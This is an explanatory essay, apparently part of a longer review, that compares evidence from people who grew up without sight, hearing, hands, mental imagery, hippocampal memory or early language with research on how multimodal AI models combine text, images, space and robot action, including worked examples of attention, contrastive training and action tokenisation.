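Many mathematicians report thinking in pictures, but some have done very well without sight. Nicholas Saunderson went blind in his first year of life and became Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge. Bernard Morin, who lost his sight as a child, worked out an explicit way to turn a sphere inside out by passing its surface through itself.

Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, gave three blind mathematicians a test of spoken statements that 15 sighted mathematicians had already taken. Two had lost their sight by the age of 11, and they judged 67 and 79 per cent of the advanced statements correctly, compared with 63 per cent for the sighted group. The third, who was blind from birth, scored 44 per cent. He may have studied less of the relevant mathematics, since he works as an engineer in computer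 science and wrote his doctorate on a branch of logic. On simpler geometry he scored 83 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the sighted group. In all three men, mathematics activated parts of the brain network usually involved in mathematics, along with some of the visual cortex.

One man blind from birth is weak evidence, but larger studies of easier mathematics agree. Kanjlia, Lane and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of visual experience modifies the neural basis of numerical thinking*, compared 17 people born blind with 19 blindfolded sighted people. The two groups did about equally well at arithmetic and used much the same frontal and parietal regions. Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, asked people to find the odd shape out by touch. Those born blind shared sighted people's sensitivity to regular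 shapes such as squares. However, *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports a difference in how visually impaired children represent numbers, perhaps because people normally associate numbers with positions in space. But according to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, blind children do as well as sighted children or better at counting and mental arithmetic, possibly because they have trained their memory for what they hear.

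Blind people can also navigate in their heads. In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* (2024), 19 people who had lost their sight before age five and 19 sighted people imagined walking between the numbers on a giant clock face and judged whether a third number was on their left or right. The groups were about equally accurate. But the sighted group's entorhinal cortex showed the six-fold signal that researchers expect from hexagonal grid cells, while the blind group's showed a four-fold signal, as if their grid were square. People, like artificial networks, can apparently do this kind of task without a hexagonal map.

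Colour is harder to replace. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. For example, when sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, but blind people did not.

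Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, blind people sorted bats with mammals by texture and with birds by shape. If they relied on remembered descriptions instead, they would probably know the most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words, but they knew the least about it. Inference fails for colour because closely related animals, such as polar bears and grizzlies, can have quite different colours. Blind people therefore reason well about the facts they have, even though they lack some.

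### Does understanding an action require being able to do it?

According to theories of *embodied cognition*, people build concepts from perception and action, and thinking about something partly re-enacts the experience of seeing or handling it. Understanding the word "kick", for example, would involve some of the same brain activity as kicking. Brain scans offer some support, since reading action words activates motor areas. But critics object that much of this evidence is correlational, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) reports. In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini (2021) distinguish three possibilities: re-enactment may be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or a side effect.

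People born without hands provide a good test because they cannot re-enact a grasp they never made. One of them, a man known as DC, judged whether drawings showed left or right hands. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports that he was as fast and accurate as the comparison group. Most people take longer when the drawing shows a hand in an awkward position, and researchers had usually explained this by supposing that people imagine moving their own hand to match. DC showed the same pattern, although he had never had hands or felt phantom ones.

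Re-enactment may still be useful when the view is poor. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), people born without arms recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. But when the experimenters replaced the actor with a few moving points of light, the participants born without arms had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions. That fits the second of Ostarek and Bottini's possibilities. The result for faces is similar. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, some people whose faces had been paralysed from birth recognised expressions as well as anyone else, though they might have developed unusually good vision to compensate.

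A defender of embodied cognition can answer that all these people had other ways to ground their concepts. Someone without hands may use their feet, and a blind person can learn the shape of a dog by touch. This is a good answer to the claim that blindness alone refutes the theory, but it also makes the theory less relevant to machines, because if almost any sense or limb can substitute for another, no particular one is necessary. A harder test would be someone who had never been able to move at all. There is much less evidence about people almost completely paralyzed from birth, and most of them can still move their eyes and watch what others do.

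### Thinking without pictures

Some people cannot voluntarily picture things in their mind, a condition called *aphantasia* that is usually lifelong. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* (2021) reports that 0.7 per cent of people have no visual imagery at all, while *Living and learning with a blind mind’s eye* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 5 per cent for aphantasia more generally.

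People with aphantasia, who have little or no voluntary mental imagery, can still answer questions that most people answer by forming a picture, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. In *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025), Jianghao Liu and Paolo Bartolomeo found that they were as accurate as other people, though slower on every kind of question except those about spatial layout. Among people who contacted researchers about their imagery, who were not a random sample, those with aphantasia were more likely than others to work in science or mathematics. People with aphantasia do report difficulties, including trouble recognising faces. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, found that they also had less vivid memories of their own lives and imagined the future in less detail.

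Liu and Bartolomeo suspect that people with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them. If so, aphantasia shows that intelligence doesn't require the *experience* of imagery, but it leaves open whether the brain needs an unconscious picture-like process.

### Knowing facts but forgetting events

Children whose hippocampus is damaged early in life often develop normally at first, but by the preschool years their parents notice that they don't remember birthday parties or what they did that day. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three such cases of *developmental amnesia* in 1997. All three patients were injured by the age of nine, and their hippocampi were between 43 and 61 per cent of the normal size. Yet they grew up with normal intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, as *Slowly learned but not forgotten* (2025) recounts. In *Semantic memory in developmental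 amnesia* (2018), Elward and Vargha-Khadem call this a conundrum, because the patients learn general facts from events that they then forget.

The best-known patient, Jon, has lost about half the volume of each hippocampus. According to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, he went to an ordinary school until he was 18 and had a verbal IQ of 108, a little above average. H.M. had already shown that an adult can lose most of this system and keep a good IQ, but Jon had to learn most of what he knows with damaged hippocampi.

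Researchers disagree about how well such patients learn facts. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* questions whether their learning is normal. It also reports an estimate that a hippocampus 40 per cent smaller than usual has probably lost nearly all its neurons. If correct, this makes the patients' achievements more remarkable. The surrounding cortex was intact in the original three cases and may have supported much of their learning.

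People with developmental amnesia also have more trouble in daily life than a normal IQ would suggest. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* (2023) reports that young people with the condition lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and depend heavily on family and teachers. Jon works as a gardener's assistant, but his memory makes the job hard. People can find their way home and remember what someone asked for that morning, so a machine with Jon's abilities would fall short of human-level general intelligence, even though it could pass many school exams.

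### Learning a first language late

About 5 per cent of deaf children have deaf parents who sign to them from birth. These children reach the same linguistic and cognitive milestones as hearing children, according to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*. So a mind can develop normally without hearing or speech. Most deaf children, however, have hearing parents who don't sign, and some of these children get no full language for years.

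That delay affects more than language. In a *false-belief* test, a child sees someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Somebody else moves the toy, and the child has to predict where the first person will look for it. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reports that deaf children with delayed language are also late to pass such tests, even when the tests use hardly any words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports weaker number skills too, and attributes them to late exposure to language rather than to the use of sign language.

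The most striking evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who met at new schools from the late 1970s invented a sign language that later pupils made richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the early signers, by then adults, did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers. Two years later, many of the early signers had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their scores had improved. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures. They used money and lived among people who count, but when a set had more than three objects, they often failed to match its number exactly.

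These adults had good eyesight, working hands and years of practical experience, and that was not enough for exact counting. The scaffold view therefore has solid support, at least for numbers. The best objection to it is that a child without language also misses conversation, stories and much of school, so the missing ingredient may be the information and not the language that normally carries it. The evidence on understanding other minds is also less tidy than the Nicaraguan results suggest. A review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025), describes a study in which hearing young adults did better than deaf ones, but the few deaf people who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. (The test was probably a written one, which may have put all the deaf participants at a disadvantage.)

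The sense through which a person receives language matters much less than having language. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned words spelled into her palm from the age of six, and later earned a university degree.

### A mind made of text

Keller still had touch, taste, smell, a body and a devoted teacher. A language model trained only on text has none of these, so it is the most extreme case available.

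In 1990, the philosopher Stevan Harnad set out the main reason to expect such a system to fail. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would find that each definition leads only to more symbols, never to a horse or a stone. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. Harnad proposed that some words must connect directly to an ability to recognise things through the senses, and that definitions can then give meaning to the others. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

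Language models have done far better than the dictionary comparison suggests they should. Harnad returns to the problem in *Language writ large* (2025), where he maintains that the models lack any grounding and suggests that some of their success comes from constraints built into language itself, which show up only at a very large scale. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) notes that researchers still disagree about how much grounding matters for meaning even in people. It is easier to test whether the lack of senses causes measurable differences, especially for words about things people see and do.

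Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 features. Seven features were not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movement of different parts of the body. The researchers gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions as the human raters, then tested whether a model's ratings matched one person's about as closely as two people's ratings matched each other.

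| Features | Comparisons in which models did about as well | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-sensory | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The match was worst for movement, as the embodied view predicts. GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, was the only model to succeed on any of the sensory or movement features. Its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was largest for features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association explained about 70 per cent of the variation in its gains. When Google's Gemini was compared with its text-only predecessor, PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. Training on images probably helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have not published enough detail to separate the causes.

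Later comparisons make the benefit of images look less certain. For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,400 questions about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells, such as whether a person's elbows are above or below their hips when their hands are behind their back. The best model then available scored 69 per cent, while people scored 86. In four pairs of models, the version that also accepted images beat the text-only version it was built from by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found that showing such models real pictures could make them worse at judging how concrete a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind.

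Newer models still associate words differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever they associated with abstract words such as "justice". The models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer feelings. No model's pattern of answers had a correlation above 0.38 with people's, while two groups of people would correlate at more than 0.9. But when the models rated how strongly words relate to emotion, touch, morality and so on, the best one reached 0.76, not far below the human ceiling of 0.87. Larger models did better at these ratings but not at the free lists. The models seem to have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do.

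A model can also come to represent words much more as people do without gaining a sense. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of some words and then tested it on others. The similarity between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Another version, trained only on Dutch sensory ratings, improved on English words and on movement, which it had not been trained to rate. A defender of grounding can rightly object that the ratings conveyed the raters' bodily experience to the model, but this means that people can pass on a good deal of such experience as numbers.

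All these studies except Yang's measure how closely a model's concepts resemble ours, not how well it thinks. Blind people sort animals by colour differently from sighted people and are no less intelligent. Language models have become very good at mathematics even though their concept of justice differs from ours. The low scores on Yang's questions are more worrying because those questions have right answers, though the models tested are now more than two years old.

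### Dispensable, replaceable or untested

| Missing from early life | What people still had | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sight | Touch, hearing, movement, language | Replaceable, except for much knowledge of colour |
| Hearing | Sight, movement, signs | Replaceable if signing starts early |
| Hands or facial movement | Sight, language, the rest of the body | Dispensable for understanding what others do |
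| Conscious imagery | Eyesight, words, a sense of space | Dispensable, at some cost to speed and memory |
| Much of the hippocampus | Nearby cortex, every sense, family support | Dispensable for school knowledge, but not for independent life |
| Language | Sight, gesture, practical experience | Not dispensable for exact number; signs or touch can replace speech |

So the strong version of the breadth claim, that a missing ability damages all the others, is false for sight, hearing and hands. It is partly true for language, because lacking language also impairs counting and probably the understanding of other people's beliefs. In every other row, something else compensated for the missing ability, so we have evidence that a mind can be general without one of these abilities, but not that it can be general without several at once.

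Nobody has grown up with no senses, no control over any part of the body and no human company, and no ethical experiment could create such a case. Text-trained models come closest to this condition, but they learned from text written by people with eyes, hands and families. No one has tested whether a mind could become general with neither senses of its own nor a record left by creatures that had them.

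## How do artificial systems join text, images, space and action?

The leading AI models no longer learn from text alone. Many also take in photographs, speech and video, and some control robots. A robot that assembles a bookcase from written instructions has to do the same things a person does, such as find the relevant hole in a panel and turn "holes on the left" into a movement. Researchers can read and change every number inside such a system, so they can test how it combines information far more directly than in a brain.

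### One sequence of vectors

A transformer works only with lists of numbers, called vectors, so engineers first convert every kind of data into vectors of the same length. Software splits text into tokens (words and word fragments) and looks up each token's vector in a table that the model has learned. Most systems cut images into small squares, called patches, and feed them in alongside the text tokens (Wu, Yu and colleagues, *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, 2024).

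A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch starts as 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers for its red, green and blue. A vision network turns these into a vector p, and a small connector converts p into the format that the language model uses:

x = W·p + b

Training sets the numbers in W and b. Slices of sound go through similar steps. The software also marks each item's position, because otherwise the model could not distinguish a mug to the left of a plate from one to the right.

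Engineers often train the vision network and the language model separately and then join them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jack Merullo and colleagues connected the two with only a single matrix like W, and that the combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. Other developers train one network on everything from the start. Mustafa Shukor and colleagues compared the approaches in 2025 by training 457 models, and found no inherent advantage in attaching a separately trained vision network.

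### How a word draws on a picture

Once everything is in one sequence, attention lets any item draw on earlier ones, whatever kind of data they came from. As with words, softmax turns the scores q · k / √d into weights, which set how much of each value v the model mixes in.

Suppose the sequence contains a picture followed by the question "What colour is the mug?" To keep the arithmetic short, the picture has three patches and each query and key has four numbers, so √d = 2. The query for "mug" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

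| Patch | Key | q · k / √d | Weight after softmax | Value (red, brown) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.84 | (1, 0) |
| Table | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| Wall | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |

Mixing the values in these proportions gives (0.84, 0.11). The vector for the word "mug" now encodes that the mug is mostly red, and later layers can use that information to produce the answer. A real model uses far longer vectors, repeats the operation many times in parallel and mixes in other words too.

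This one operation both selects a relevant patch and binds a colour to the right object, because the red comes from the patch that matched "mug". The binding is imperfect. The result also includes a little of the table's brown, and a model that gave two similar panels equal weight would mix up their features.

### Matching pictures with captions

The vision network often comes from a different kind of training. In 2021 OpenAI trained a pair of networks called CLIP on 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. One network turns a picture into a vector u, and the other turns a caption into a vector t. For each picture in a batch, the program calculates how strongly the networks favour its own caption over all the captions tⱼ in the batch:

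p = exp(u · t / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(u · tⱼ / τ)

Here τ controls how much small differences count. If a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of two other captions, and τ is 0.1, then p = 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7) ≈ 0.79. Training raises p, so matching pictures and captions end up with similar vectors.

The networks learn only what helps them choose among the captions in the batch. Few batches contain both "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so a network can do well without relying much on word order. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues found in 2022 that such models often confused sentences like these.

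### From vectors to movement

A vision-language-action model takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, produces movements as if they were words. It divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and outputs a step number for each direction, each rotation and the gripper. If the arm can move between −5 and +5 centimetres at a time, a movement of 1.2 centimetres falls in step 158:

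256 × (1.2 + 5) ÷ 10 = 158.7, rounded down to 158

The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and repeats. The largest version of RT-2 could do this only one to three times a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping bolt.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a faster method in its π0 model in 2024. A smaller network, which draws on the main model's vectors through attention, starts with random numbers for the next 50 movements and refines them together in ten steps:

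A ← A + (1/10) · f(A, picture, instruction)

A is the list of movements, and f is the correction the network has learned to make. The result is a smooth stretch of motion rather than a series of small jerks.

Neither method requires the system to predict what its movements will do. A *world model* does this explicitly. It takes the current situation z, in vector form, and a possible action a, and estimates the next situation:

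z′ = F(z, a)

The cerebellum seems to make a similar prediction about the body. To plan, the software tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It can plan a route around a table this way without a separate map made of grid cells, as long as its predictions stay accurate over several steps.

### Connecting models through text

Engineers can also keep the models separate and have them exchange messages. A vision model describes the panel, a language model reads the description and writes "turn the panel over", and a robot controller carries out the command. A language model can use tools in the same way. It writes a calculation or a search query in an agreed format, ordinary software runs it, and the result is added to the model's sequence as text. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes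 ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions, so that the result of one action can change the plan for the next.

This needs little or no extra training, and people can read the messages. But the receiving model gets only the information that a message includes. For example, "a panel with three holes" omits the panel's angle, and the language model can query for the angle only if it has identified the angle as relevant. Attention avoids this problem because each layer can access the image patches directly.

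### A hub inside the model

A model that takes in words and pictures as one sequence could still represent them in different sets of vectors. Wu and colleagues suspected instead that language models develop something like the semantic hub that Patterson and Lambon Ralph propose for the brain.

The first test used 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. A model's vectors for matching sentences were more alike than those for unrelated ones, most clearly in the middle layers. The second test took the model's last step, which turns a vector into a prediction of the next word, and applied it to vectors from the middle layers. When Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, its middle-layer vectors were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. The vectors became closer to the Chinese word only near the last layer. A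 model trained mostly on Chinese showed the opposite pattern.

The results for pictures were similar but weaker. The vectors for a picture and its caption were more alike than those for mismatched pairs, though the training had not directly rewarded this. For patches of plain colour, the closest word in the model's whole vocabulary was the name of that colour a little over 20 per cent of the time in the best layers, which is far above chance.

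The experimenters also tested whether changing the vectors would change the output. When a model was about to complete "4=1+" with 3, they added the difference between its vectors for the English words "two" and "three", and it wrote 2 instead. The model then wrote "+1", which made the sum correct again. When the change to the vectors was large enough, this worked in more than 90 per cent of cases. So the model's later steps use the shared vectors.

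### A workspace inside the model

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something closer to Baars's workspace, in which many specialised systems can use one result. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated a vector v that shows how a small change δ in a middle layer affects the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later:

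change in the word's score ≈ v · δ

The effect was averaged over a thousand texts, so v reflects what the model is generally ready to output, not only its next output.

These vectors account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but flexible reasoning seems to depend on them. When researchers had Claude silently work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the vectors for 9 and then 7 became active. They also had Claude read a Spanish passage and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. Suppressing the strongest of these vectors left most basic abilities intact but impaired tasks that required several steps of reasoning.

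Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, welcome the parallel between the brain and Claude but list several differences. The theory predicts special neurons with long fibres in the brain, whereas Claude uses the same units for workspace and routine information. The brain keeps information active by circulating it, whereas Claude passes it through the layers once for each token. Claude's workspace holds about six distinct ideas at a time, a little more than the three or four that people can usually keep in mind. The two neuroscientists have a stake in the theory, but in the same commentary Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

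### Do separate models converge?

Wu and Gurnee each looked inside one model at a time. Huh and colleagues' bolder *Platonic representation hypothesis* is that networks trained on different data, even when one learns from text and another from images, are converging on one shared representation of the world. They reason that the more tasks a network has, the fewer ways it has to succeed at all of them, so larger and more general models have less room to differ.

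To test this, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of items that the two lists have in common:

score = (items on both lists) ÷ 10

Chance would give about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores, even though the vision models had trained on images alone.

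Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that 1,024 pictures were too few to reveal differences between vision and language models. If only one other picture shows a car, both models will pick it as the closest match, however differently they represent cars. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car at the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the lists of closest matches grew in proportion to the collection, the agreement between text and images held steady. So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently.

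Other researchers question how the scores are calculated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large networks can score higher by chance, partly because researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best. When they corrected for this by shuffling the captions, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike on one common measure (0.86) than trained ones (0.61), so some similarity comes from their shared design. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, conclude that the hypothesis proposes a very strong kind of agreement but is based on a weak test.

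In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues defend part of the original finding. Koepke's team had found that the scores of recent language models stopped rising with their ability on reasoning tests. Herbst's team blames the short, messy Wikipedia captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Agreement had no significant relationship with skill at mathematical word problems. Separately trained vision and language models had agreement scores above 0.3, higher than the score for CLIP's two networks but far below the 0.5 or so that two models of the same kind reach.

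In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) moved meanings from one model to another. They calculated vectors like Gurnee's for Llama-3.1, a text-only model, and Qwen3-VL, which handles images, and used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best aligned the two sets. They then rotated a direction they had not used for the fitting, from "dog" towards "elephant", and added it to the left half of an image of two dogs. Qwen3-VL identified the left animal as an elephant but still identified the right one as a dog. In many such tests with four language models, the change succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

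Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, so it could have learned the arrangement of words from the text. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test on image classifiers trained without text. The transfer still worked, but it was only about a fifth as strong as with the classifier's own vectors, and two-thirds of the effect applied equally to closely related categories. Vision networks trained without labels showed no reliable match of this kind. People had chosen the classifiers' categories, so even the classifiers trained without text had learned some of the human way of dividing up the world.

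Models of space and movement also show some evidence of convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that, for several pairs of good world models, a simple mapping could connect parts of the two models without spoiling their planning. However, these models learned the same environments, so they had more in common than a text model and an image model do.

### Specialised parts that nobody designed

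Language models have both a shared representation and specialised parts. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether models separate language from reasoning as the brain does. They gave six models, with between 24 and 123 billion weights, 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about people.

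Each problem came with a near-copy that had a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each unit in part of the network, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the difference:

contribution = (activity on original − activity on near-copy) × effect of the unit on the answer

The researchers then compared the top 0.1 per cent of units for every pair of tasks. On average, tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these units, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0 per cent. The researchers tested whether the units mattered by replacing each unit's activity with the activity it would have had on the near-copy, then measuring how much this impaired other tasks.

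| Units disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

A model with disrupted language units made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as well as before, much like S.A. after his illness. In GPT-2, a 2019 model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This suggests that the divisions between kinds of reasoning reflect the ability to solve the problems and not just the problems' vocabulary. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) had asked a similar question about grammar and its wider uses in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*,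 and Han's team reads their results as evidence of some separation.

Han and colleagues conclude that this kind of division may be a general property of intelligent systems. Brains save energy by using few neurons at a time, but nothing in the models' training rewards using few units, so energy can't be the only reason for specialisation. They suggest that separate units keep different computations from interfering with one another. That is plausible, but all six models are transformers trained on human writing, and they may have learned its divisions between subjects. The researchers also sorted the tasks by the brain network they expected to handle them, and many of these tasks haven't been tried on people in a scanner.

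### How text can teach reasoning

Fedorenko, one of the senior researchers on Han's team, also argues that people don't think with their language network. This is compatible with a language model being able to reason, because "language" means different things in the two cases. The brain's language network retrieves word meanings and builds sentences. A model's training text also contains proofs, computer programs, repair manuals and arguments, all of which record the results of people's reasoning. In a detective novel, an example Han's team gives, predicting the words near the end requires narrowing down the suspects, guessing their motives and perhaps working out the path of a bullet. Training strengthens whatever computation improves the prediction, and according to Han's results most of that computation happens outside the units that handle grammar.

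Many models also write out long chains of steps before they answer. Writing gives a model a place to store intermediate results, and each new token gives it another pass through its layers. This doesn't show that models think in language, any more than doing long division on paper shows that a person does. The 9 and 7 in Gurnee's experiment show that Claude can also take short steps without writing them down.

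The brain evidence suggests that a system with good grammar and no other abilities would fail at reasoning, and GPT-2 was close to such a system. But the evidence doesn't imply that a system must fail at reasoning because it was trained on text.

### When one domain helps another

To measure transfer between kinds of data, researchers train otherwise similar models with and without one of them. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2023 and summarised the results for any two kinds of data roughly as follows:

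joint error = average of the separate errors − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the benefit of learning both together. The last two terms are the harm from competition between them, which shrinks as the number of weights N and the amount of data D grow. A and B set its size, and α and β set how fast it shrinks. Small models therefore tend to do worse when they learn both at once, while large ones can do better. The formula predicted roughly how big a model of text and speech had to be before the benefit exceeded the harm, and a model with 30 billion weights did outperform separate models for text and speech.

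Google's PaLM-E, also from 2023, showed the same effect of size. Its developers trained language models further on images and robot data. The smallest version, with 12 billion weights, lost 87 per cent of its performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4 per cent.

Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding computer code to a model's early training improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 per cent compared with training on text alone. Training on mathematics helps with other subjects less dependably, and its effect evidently depends on the training method. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The copy that learned by trial and error also improved at other subjects, while the copy that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at them.

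**Text and images.** Training on text seems to help AI systems interpret images. In 2025, Junlin Han, Shengbang Tong and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text, and only then connected them to a vision network. Models trained on more code, mathematics and science were better at reasoning about pictures.

The evidence that training on images improves performance on language tasks is weaker. Huh and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for this claim. But in that report, the versions with and without vision had identical scores on the bar exam, and the version with vision did better on one mathematics test and worse on another. Some of the exams contained diagrams, so the gains may come from seeing the diagrams. In Yang's later comparison, image training added about two points on questions about the senses, which also suggests a small effect.

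**Robot bodies.** The clearest example of transfer in robotics comes from the Open X-Embodiment project of 2023, which pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. Researchers tested one of Google's robots on skills that appeared only in recordings of a different, smaller arm. A model trained on the Google robot's own data succeeded 27 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model trained on the pooled data. Without the smaller arm's recordings, success fell to 43 per cent, so most of the gain came from those recordings. But the pooled data made no difference to how well the robot handled new objects and backgrounds (61 per cent, against 62 without it). A smaller model also failed to benefit when a robot already had plenty of its own data, as one would expect from Aghajanyan's formula.

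**Human video.** There is far more video of human hands than of robot hands, so transfer from human to robot would be very useful. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a model on robot data and recordings of people doing household tasks, then tested it on robots in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. The recordings roughly doubled performance when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robots and places, but hardly helped when it had little such training. The benefit a model gets from data in one domain can therefore depend on its earlier training in another.

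Training a model to control movement can also damage what it has learned from text. In 2025, the same company attached a new, untrained movement network to its main model and found that the network's early error signals degraded the main model's knowledge. Its engineers blocked those signals from reaching the main model, which still learned about movement by predicting simplified action tokens. The robots then followed instructions better and learned faster.

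### Building in the brain's organisation

Some designers copy the brain's division of labour. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues split each layer of existing language models into four *experts*, named after brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A small router sends each token to one of them. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models also send tokens to different parts of the network, but they do so to save computation, and their designers don't assign each part a role. AlKhamissi's team trained each expert on examples from its domain, then trained the whole system.

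The resulting models did about as well on reasoning tests as comparable models without the brain-like division, and sometimes better. Switching off the logic expert especially hurt performance in mathematics, and users could steer an answer by favouring one expert over another. Han and colleagues say the division preserves reasoning and makes the model easier to interpret and control.

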